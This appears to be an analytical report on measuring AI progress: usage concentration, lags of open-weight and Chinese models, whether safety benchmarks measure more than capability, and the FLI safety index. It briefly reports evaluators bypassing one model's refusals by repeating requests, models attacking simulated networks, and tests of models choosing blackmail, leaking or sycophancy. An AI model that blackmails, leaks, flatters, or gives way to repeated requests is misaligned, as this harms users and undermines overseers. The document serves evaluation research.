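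The index can use any kind of share, including shares of use, revenue, computing power or records. H is about 0.67 for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whether calculated from their shares of the rise in the record or their shares of days in the lead, which is the concentration of a market with one and a half equal firms. But a developer that is always half a point behind the leader has a share of zero in both calculations, so H for records doesn't measure how close the race is.

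H for usage shares is more informative, because it determines how far one firm's luck can move an average. Xavier Gabaix showed this for whole economies in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011). The older assumption was that the ups and downs of individual firms cancel out in a large economy. If N equal firms each have independent shocks of typical size σ, the typical movement of the total is σ/√N, which is tiny when N is in the millions. With unequal firms the formula becomes:

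typical movement of the total = σ × √H

When a few firms are very large, H stays high no matter how many small firms there are, and the shocks no longer cancel. Gabaix estimated that shocks specific to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in US output growth.

The formula also applies to a usage-weighted mean of AI scores. If each developer's score typically moves by ten points a year, independently of the others, the mean moves by about one point with a hundred equal developers, five points with four equal developers, and 6.5 points with the four unequal developers in the example. The frontier is even more sensitive to one developer's gains, because any developer that pulls ahead moves it by the full amount of its lead.

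The weak part of this analogy is its assumption that AI developers are independent. They hire from one another, buy similar chips and copy successful methods, as they did with reasoning models. Their scores therefore tend to rise together, and a jump in the average may come from an idea the whole field shares, even if one firm announced it first.

### Splitting an average into improvement and switching

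A usage-weighted mean can rise because models improve or because users move to better ones. In productivity research, an industry's output per worker can likewise rise because factories improve or because the better factories grow. Two methods from that field separate these causes. The analyses of AI models by Epoch AI and by government testers discussed below use neither method, so this section applies the methods to AI as an illustration.

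Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes introduced the simpler one in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (1996). It splits the weighted mean P at a single date into two parts:

P = p̄ + Σ (s_i − s̄)(p_i − p̄)

Here p_i is firm i's productivity (in this case, a developer's score), s_i is its share, and p̄ and s̄ are the plain means of scores and shares. The sum, called the covariance term, is positive when the higher-scoring firms have the larger shares. In the invented example, the plain mean of 148.75 and the covariance term of 5.75 add up to the weighted mean of 154.5. The leader's release raises the plain mean to 151.25 and the covariance term to 9.25, so 2.5 points of the weighted mean's six-point rise come from the plain mean and 3.5 from the covariance term.

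One developer produced the entire 2.5-point rise in the plain mean, which could be mistaken for progress across the field. The covariance term also rose, although no user switched, because the developer that already had the most users improved. The Olley-Pakes formula shows how far use is concentrated on the best models, but the median is needed to show whether the other models improved.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan, in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), split the change between two dates and allowed firms to enter and leave. Writing 0 and 1 for the two dates and Δ for the change between them, the change in the weighted mean is the sum of five terms:

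- within: Σ s_i0 × Δp_i, the firms' own improvement at their old shares
- between: Σ (p_i0 − P_0) × Δs_i, the movement of shares towards firms that were already above average
- cross: Σ Δs_i × Δp_i, which is positive when firms that improve also gain share
- entry: Σ s_i1 × (p_i1 − P_0), summed over new firms
- exit: −Σ s_i0 × (p_i0 − P_0), summed over firms that have left

The within, between and cross terms cover only firms present at both dates, so an example that uses all five terms needs one firm to enter and another to exit. Suppose the leader again rises from 160 to 170 and its share grows from 0.6 to 0.65. The developers at 150 and 145 do not change, the one at 140 closes, and a newcomer enters at 155 with a share of 0.05. The weighted mean rises from 154.5 to 162.75.

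| Term | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Within | 0.6 × 10 | 6.00 |
| Between | 5.5 × 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Cross | 0.05 × 10 | 0.50 |
| Entry | 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Exit | 0.1 × 14.5 | 1.45 |
| Total | | 8.25 |

Because of rounding, the five entries add up to 8.26 instead of 8.25. The exit term is the second largest, at 1.45 points. That gain came from the weakest developer leaving and its users moving to better models, without anyone building anything new. The within term, 6 points, comes entirely from one developer, so an analyst who wants to separate concentrated gains from broad ones has to list that term by developer.

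AI differs from factories in two ways that matter for this method. A closed factory stops producing, but people can keep using an open-weight model after its developer has left the market, so exit is rarely complete. Statistical agencies also know how much each factory produces, whereas AI developers hold most of the data on who uses which model. Without reliable usage shares, researchers can calculate only the unweighted measures with any confidence.

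### How far followers lag behind

Several groups have measured how long it takes open-weight or Chinese models to match the best closed or American ones. Epoch AI measured the open-weight lag on the ECI in early 2026 and, in a separate analysis, the Chinese lag from 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on cyberattack tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points.

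| Followers and leaders | Tests | Models or period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | ECI | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | ECI | Jan to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind US | ECI | from 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind US | Five domains | Apr 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Cyber | Released Jan to Sep 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
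| Open-weight behind closed | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | 9 public benchmarks | Undated | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight behind closed | 8 private benchmarks | Undated | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

Most of the spread comes from three choices: what counts as catching up, which tests to use and which models to compare.

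Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag between open-weight and closed models depends on a generous rule for catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, they drew random samples of the benchmark results, refitted the index on each one, and counted the open-weight model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Noisier scores therefore produce a shorter lag, because they make it harder to show that the closed model is better.

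If the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is about seven months. These results therefore best support a lag of six or seven months, though the uncertainty allows one as short as four.

The Chinese figure uses a different rule, which treats two models as level if their scores are within one point. Under this rule, the lag has been as long as 14 months, because no Chinese model matched GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the Chinese and open-weight lags largely compare the same models. The different rules explain part of the gap between the seven-month and three-month averages, and Meta's Llama models, which are American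 and open-weight, may explain another part.

Refitting the index can also shift a lag. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in the edition that Epoch AI used for the Chinese comparison and 146.6 in the July 2026 edition, although the model had not changed. At 14 points a year, the difference equals nearly two months of progress.

### Public tests and held-out tests

The choice of tests affects the measured gap more than the catch-up rule does. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model appeared to match Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and two of the nine benchmarks it ran on the model were not public.

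The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 was small on familiar public tests and wide elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 96 per cent for GPT-5.5. It scored 44 per cent against 78 on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages. On difficult cybersecurity exercises it scored 32 per cent against 71, though CAISI estimated the 32 from a subset of the tasks. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

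Epoch AI, like CAISI, places DeepSeek V4 Pro next to GPT-5, with scores of 149.7 and 150.0 in the July edition of its index. The two organisations use different tests and different statistical models, so their agreement makes the eight-month lag fairly convincing for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek did not have the best open-weight model at the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.4 in the same edition.

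The online analysis found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models lagging closed ones by about four months more on private tests than on public ones. Training to the test would produce this pattern, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of it. Epoch AI adds that closed developers do not always release their best models, in which case the true lag is longer than comparisons of released models would suggest.

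### Is the gap closing?

The published figures show different trends. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, take CAISI's trend lines, which compare American and Chinese models over several domains, to mean that the gap is widening. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag also grew slightly, from three months to four. The online analysis found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek R1.

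AISI found a narrower gap than before, but only on cyber tasks. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short exercises, which ranged from work for technical novices to work for experts with more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

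AISI also ran the models on longer exercises, in which a model attacks a simulated company network from start to finish. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it came out. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either cyber skill or the ability to plan over a long task.

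AISI found a narrowing gap and CAISI found a widening one, but the two organizations measured different abilities, so their results do not conflict. AISI's earlier figure of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. Neither result supports a general claim that open-weight models are catching up or falling behind.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences, and cost 40 per cent less. American officials had taken comfort from estimates that Chinese models lagged by 6 to 12 months, but Axios suggested that this lead had collapsed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6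 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Claude Opus 4.8 was then seven weeks old, so the benchmark count implies a lag of under two months. But Moonshot published the 35 results itself, and DeepSeek's own results had also implied a lag of about two months for V4 Pro before CAISI tested the model and estimated eight months. A ranking by users' preferences has a different weakness, because it shows which answers people like and doesn't test long or specialised work. The early evidence on Kimi K3 is therefore consistent with either a real jump or a much smaller one.

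### How quickly one developer's gain spreads

If other developers need only months to catch up, one firm's gain might become progress across the field before most people notice the difference. The best test case is OpenAI's o1, which was released on 17 December 2024 and scored 142.7 in Epoch AI's July edition. The table shows when other developers first released a model that scored at least as high.

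| Developer | Model | Released | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 98 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 156 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | 204 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 Jul 2025 | 220 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 324 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | 22 Dec 2025 | 370 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 Apr 2026 | 477 |

DeepSeek's R1 came within about three points of o1 34 days after o1's release, but DeepSeek did not match o1 until late 2025. Half of these eight developers had matched o1 about seven months after its release, and Meta took nearly 16 months. The gain therefore spread from one company to the typical large developer within a year.

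The nearest rival usually catches up much faster. Another company surpassed each of the nine records that OpenAI set from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro after 42 to 216 days, with a median of 98. Capabilities take longer to reach cheap hardware, but they still spread quickly. In a review of its work in 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures.

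These figures describe how fast others reach an old score while the frontier keeps rising. The gap in ability can therefore widen even if the lag stays the same. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points when the frontier rises by 6 points a year and about 8 points when it rises by 14. Google matched o1 in just over three months, but on 9 June 2026 it was more than six points behind the leaders, although it had gained about ten points since Gemini 2.5 Pro.

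Large, sudden advances may also spread more slowly than ordinary ones. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, released two months later, matched models from February and earlier. AISI says its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps. Nobody can measure the lag behind a gain until a follower has caught up, so average lags leave out the gains that followers are finding hardest to copy.

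Safeguards do not spread along with capability. AISI met few refusals when it tested recent open-weight models, and it overcame those of DeepSeek V4 Pro by repeating the request a few times. One run of the long network exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models, four to seven months by its estimate, as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same protections.

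## Whether a safety score measures more than capability

When a developer trains a larger model, some of its safety scores usually rise even if nobody at the company has worked on safety. A larger model contains more knowledge, and several safety benchmarks consist of questions about facts or moral conventions. To tell whether safety work is achieving anything, evaluators have to separate this part of the gain from the rest.

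In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define differential safety progress as technical improvement that disproportionately benefits a model's safety properties compared with its other properties. A training method that makes a model refuse more weapons requests without changing its mathematics score would qualify, but making a model larger so that it answers more trivia questions correctly would not, even if the questions came from a truthfulness benchmark.

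Safetywashing, or presenting capability gains as safety gains, can be unintentional. Ren and colleagues describe researchers whose work is labeled safety because they belong to a safety team, companies that quote flattering scores for public relations, and applicants who describe capability work as safety work to win grants. They propose a statistical test to replace arguments about which research counts as safety research.

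### How the test works

The test starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and MedQA (medical questions). They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate the others.

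They then reduced the 12 columns to one number per model with principal component analysis. This method looks for the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. The set of weights is the first principal component, and a model's weighted total is its capability score:

capability score of model i = Σ_j (B_ij × w_j)

B_ij is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and w_j is that benchmark's weight. The 26 scores ran from −7.56 for Alibaba's smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral. This one component captured about 71 per cent of the variance in the table, so a single number describes these models fairly well. The ECI also gives each model one number but, unlike this method, can handle missing results.

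In the last step, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues call this result the capabilities correlation. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, so a positive correlation means more capable models tend to get better safety scores.

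For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.82 between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

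### What the 2024 results showed

The paper prints correlations as percentages, so its 82 per cent for ETHICS appears here as 0.82.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that suit human preferences | 0.79 |
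| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resists automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

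The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on MMLU, not with the 12-benchmark score. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability. They found much the same pattern when they compared safety scores with the computing power used in training, for the 21 models with available estimates. ETHICS, for example, had a correlation of 0.82 with computing power too.

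Small changes in scoring can determine whether a safety benchmark measures more than capability. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence, and another is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent, both are perfectly calibrated. But the penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the stronger one. Lower scores are better, so the stronger model appears better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for calibration error alone.

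When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA questions, the correlation between their scores and capability is 0.33 if graders look only at whether an answer is true. It rises to 0.73 if graders also require the answer to be informative, which rules out replies such as "I have no comment".

Strongly negative correlations with capability need as much care as strongly positive ones. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and reverses the score, so a model looks safer the less it knows. Ren and colleagues consider such tests not prone to safetywashing, because a developer cannot raise the score by building a more capable model. But with a correlation of −0.88, WMDP tracks capability as closely as ETHICS does. A developer could get an excellent score by releasing a weak model, and that score would not be evidence of its safety work.

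The paper goes further and calls alignment theory, the attempt to reason from long-term risks to research problems, "a counterproductive paradigm". The evidence does not support such a broad claim. It shows that benchmarks of human preference, such as MT-Bench, mostly reward ability, but not whether the theory is wrong or the benchmarks are a poor test of it. The study also reported an unfavorable result for one of its own authors' benchmarks. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who conceived the study, had led the creation of ETHICS, which was among the benchmarks most closely tied to capability.

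All the models in the study were open-weight and available by 2024. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the only Google models were two small ones from its Gemma series. The figures therefore don't describe today's models or the firms that set most capability records.

### Newer models give different answers

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar test on newer models. They began with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, then expanded the set to 41 models from 12 developers in July 2026. Their capability score is the average of a model's standardised results on MMLU and on GPQA, the science test.

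They compared it with two kinds of behaviour. In one test, models made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail somebody or leak information. In the other, the models received 50 forbidden requests in each of three published jailbreak formats. A higher score again means a safer model.

| Safety test | 2024–25 models | All models | 95% interval, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
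| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.54 to +0.22 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | +0.03 to +0.60 |

More capable models were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in the older group, but that relationship nearly disappeared in the larger one. The jailbreak correlation became moderately positive, whereas it was between −0.28 and −0.43 on the three jailbreak tests of 2024. This may be because the developers of today's strongest models put more effort into refusal training. But the tests also differ, and for both kinds of behaviour the uncertainty range for the change between the two groups includes zero.

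Other recent evidence is also mixed on whether safety rises or falls with capability. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, a model's safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with its user rating on LMArena. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour and found several whose creators reported that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. The reviewers did not check those results.

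The newer tests mostly observe models' behavior, while most of the high correlations from 2024 came from tests of their knowledge, so the two sets of results are compatible. A question-and-answer test of safety may still mostly measure knowledge in 2026.

A correlation found in a small group of models can also disappear when more models are added. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, asks a model to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Across the first nine models, the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. The benchmark's official score, which combines two kinds of accuracy in spotting unsafe records, still had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU in the larger group. Another weakness of the official score is that a program that always answered "unsafe"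 would get 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

The capability measure in this study is also crude. MMLU and GPQA test static knowledge, not the ability to plan or use tools, and GPQA is nearly saturated for the most capable models, for which the relationship between capability and safety matters most.

### Why dozens of models are fewer than they look

Every correlation above treats each model as independent evidence, but models from one developer are not independent because they share training data, training methods and company rules about what to refuse. A company that trains its models hard against jailbreaks will shift all their scores at once.

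The 26 models in the 2024 study belonged to eight families, and eight of the models were versions of Qwen. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for how much information such grouped data contain about an average:

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models, r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between families, and k is the average family size, averaged over models so that larger families count more. For the 2024 study k is 4.6. If half the variation lay between families, the 26 models would count as about nine independent ones. If all of it did, they would count as fewer than six.

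The loss is smaller for a correlation when each family covers a wide range of capability, as the eight Qwen models did, from the weakest model in the study to the seventh strongest. But these models mainly show what happens when one company trains the same kind of model at different sizes, and another company's models might behave differently.

Wang and colleagues found that safety scores depend heavily on the developer, even among models of similar capability. Three models with nearly the same capability score got 0.99 (OpenAI's o3-mini), 0.70 (xAI's Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3) on the blackmail and leaking test. Among 33 models from seven developers, the developer accounted for about half of the variation that remained on that test after adjusting for capability, and two-thirds on the jailbreak test. These shares fall to 34 and 57 per cent after a correction for the small number of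 models. Dropping any one developer left the corrected share between 27 and 39 per cent on the blackmail and leaking test and between 41 and 69 per cent on the jailbreak test.

Such grouping can reverse the apparent relationship between capability and safety. Suppose three developers have each released three models, and the safety score is the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses.

| Developer | Capability of its three models | Safety of its three models |
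|---|---|---|
| A | 120, 125, 130 | 52, 50, 48 |
| B | 135, 140, 145 | 67, 65, 63 |
| C | 150, 155, 160 | 82, 80, 78 |

Across all nine models, the Spearman correlation is 0.80, which would be statistically significant if the models were treated as independent. Within each developer it is −1, because each new model is more capable but less safe than the one before it. The positive correlation comes entirely from differences between companies, because C is both the most capable developer and the most careful, and A is neither.

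An analyst who ignored which company developed each model would make the wrong forecast. A straight line through all nine points rises by 0.86 safety points for each point of capability, which suggests that ten more points of capability would bring 8.6 more points of safety. If each company continued its own pattern, ten more points of capability would instead lower its safety score by four points. The nine models also provide only three independent observations for comparing companies. Even if safety were unrelated to capability, the rankings of three companies on the two measures would be identical one time in six.

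Few firms build frontier models, so real data have the same weakness. Adding ten more models from OpenAI and Anthropic would enlarge a study's sample but add little evidence about whether capability itself makes models safer.

### A term for each developer

The usual remedy is a regression that allows every developer its own starting level:

S_id = a_d + β × C_id + e_id

S_id and C_id are the safety and capability scores of model i from developer d. The term a_d captures what that developer's models have in common, such as a strict refusal policy. The slope β measures how safety changes with capability among models from the same developer, and e_id is the unexplained remainder. In the invented example, β is −0.4, which is the pattern every developer shows.

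Models from one developer can deviate from the line together, so the analyst should cluster the standard errors by developer, which treats each developer, not each model, as the independent unit. Clustering works well with several dozen developers but tends to understate the uncertainty with only a few. With a dozen or fewer, it is safer to resample developers rather than individual models, or to remove each developer in turn and see how far the result moves.

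Wang and colleagues used both methods, though they did not fit a regression with developer terms. AgentHarm is a benchmark that measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. After adjusting for capability, they found that its safety score correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, and a test on individual models gave a p-value of about 0.0005. Resampling the eight developers instead gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no AgentHarm result, and assuming that both were very safe widened the interval to between −0.22 and 0.90. The relationship is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the test on individual models suggests.

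Leaving out one developer can change even the sign of a result. Across 18 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and recognition of safe records on R-Judge was 0.02, but it ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer Wang and colleagues left out.

With developer terms, a company with a single model in the data contributes nothing to β, so the estimate depends on the few companies that release many models. Developer terms also don't separate scale from safety work done between releases. If a company's newest model is both larger and better trained to refuse, the whole gain goes into β as an effect of capability. Comparing models of different sizes that the same company trained in the same way would come closer to isolating scale.

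### Comparisons inside one developer's models

Wang and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each of the six developers with at least four models.

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
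| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Weighted mean | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

The weighted means are close to the correlations for all models, +0.34 and −0.16, but the pattern differs between companies. More capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI were safer on both tests, while those from Meta, Google and Mistral were less safe on both. None of the 12 figures is reliable alone, since four models ranked at random would give a perfect +1 or −1 about one time in 12. Even so, a single correlation for the whole field would describe these companies poorly.

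In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) provide more recent comparisons within model families. They wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice, such as a stateless person who might be detained for going to the police. An AI judge scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The paper's "Capability" score measures whether the user could act on the advice, not the model's general ability, so "feasibility" is a clearer name. Its harm scores, where higher is safer, measure whether following the advice could lead to physical danger or to punishment by family, employer or community.

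| Developer | Models compared | Change in feasibility | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.49 |

Claude's and Gemini's advice became much easier to act on but hardly any safer. The paper's heading for these results, "Safety Does Not Follow Capability", is too strong for OpenAI, whose safety score rose from 2.59 to 3.08. Most of that gain was in physical safety, which rose by 0.75, compared with 0.23 for social safety.

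Safety and feasibility scores rise together across all 15 models, with a rank correlation of about 0.87. The four weakest models scored badly on both, and without them the correlation is 0.68. A straight line fitted to all 15 models rises 0.47 safety points for each feasibility point. Adding a term for each developer lowers the slope to 0.39, but this modest change does not necessarily mean that company differences hardly matter.

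The slope of 0.39 comes mostly from OpenAI, however. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have more than one model in the data, and OpenAI's four range from the small open-weight GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-6.1 Sol. Those four models account for 83 per cent of the within-developer variation in feasibility. Without them, the slope is 0.09. The regression removes differences between companies, but a dominant developer can still determine the slope if its models cover the widest range.

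Rank correlation also hides how much safety rises with ability, because it measures only how consistently the two scores move together. Google's four models, which include Gemma 4, are in the same order on both scores, so their rank correlation is 1. Yet from the bottom of that ranking to the top, safety rises by only 0.20 points while feasibility rises by 0.85. Evaluators should therefore report the slope as well.

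These comparisons rely on one benchmark and on a judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, that was also one of the 15 models. A second judge, GPT-5.5, agreed closely on a subset of answers, but it was also one of the 15. The judge gave both scores, so any general preference for a certain style of answer would make them rise together. Iranmanesh and colleagues also observed that weak models often gave short, generic answers that avoided dangerous suggestions. This makes weak models look safer than their usefulness would suggest, and it probably makes the relationship between ability and safe advice look weaker than it is.

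### When scale makes a model safer

A natural objection to subtracting the part of a safety score that capability explains is that doing so discards real progress. A patient who asks a chatbot about medicines benefits if a larger model makes fewer errors, whatever the reason. On this view, a safety gain caused by scale is still a safety gain, and a company has every right to say that its new model is more truthful.

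The objection is correct about the level of safety. An evaluator measuring how often a given model gives false or harmful answers should report the raw rate. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve properties such as truthfulness, but they argue that overall risk need not fall, because the same gains increase what a model could contribute to an attack. In their data, the models that did best on TruthfulQA also tended to know the most about biological weapons.

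A laboratory that spent a year on truthfulness and also trained a model ten times larger cannot tell from the final score which of the two helped. The best comparison applies the new technique to one model and leaves an otherwise identical model unchanged. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making this comparison once a benchmark becomes popular, and cite an earlier case in which the field moved from measures that controlled for capability to ones that did not. They prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design, as calibration error does.

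Their test can also be unfair to good safety work. If the richest companies train the most capable models and also spend the most on safeguards, a benchmark of safeguards will correlate highly with capability even though scale did nothing to improve them. This may explain the positive jailbreak correlation in the 2026 data. A high correlation is therefore a reason to investigate a benchmark, partly through the comparisons within developers. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

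The source of a safety gain matters most for forecasting. If past gains came from safety research, future safety depends on that research continuing to succeed. If they came from scale, the optimistic forecast is that they will continue as models grow. Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that scaling alone will not solve.

But a relationship among past models may not hold for more capable ones, and a falling error rate may not be enough. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100, and its successor in one out of 200. If people give the successor four times as many tasks, the number of serious mistakes doubles. Each mistake may also do more damage, because people trust a better model with more important work. Safety that depends on scale would then have improved as measured by the error rate, even though the total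 danger had increased.

If developers leave such problems to scale, they can release a model long before the next one fixes its faults, and copies of a faulty open-weight model stay in use even after that.

The source of a safety gain also affects how it spreads between companies. Other developers should get the gains that come with capability as they catch up, but each has to build its own protections against jailbreaks.

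## Judging the field by its leader, its typical firm or its weakest

Some developers protect the public far better than others, so any safety score for the whole field depends on how the evaluator combines the companies' results. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is useful for seeing how much this choice matters, because its reviewers grade nine companies on the same scale.

### Nine companies on one scale

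The Institute published the Summer 2026 edition in July. It uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): how a company tests its flagship models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too
- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, user privacy, the company's record of incidents and its military work
- Safety Frameworks (4): the company's published policy for managing severe risks
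- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities
- Governance and Accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10): openness about products, risks, incidents and lobbying

Seven reviewers, most of them university researchers, received the evidence on 3 June and graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They held every company to the same absolute standards, whatever its size or country. The Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. It then averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. On its scale an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

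Because each domain has equal weight, an indicator can count for more when its domain has fewer of them. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one of the four in Existential Safety would count two and a half times as much as one of the ten in Information Sharing.

| Company | Score | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
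| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – |

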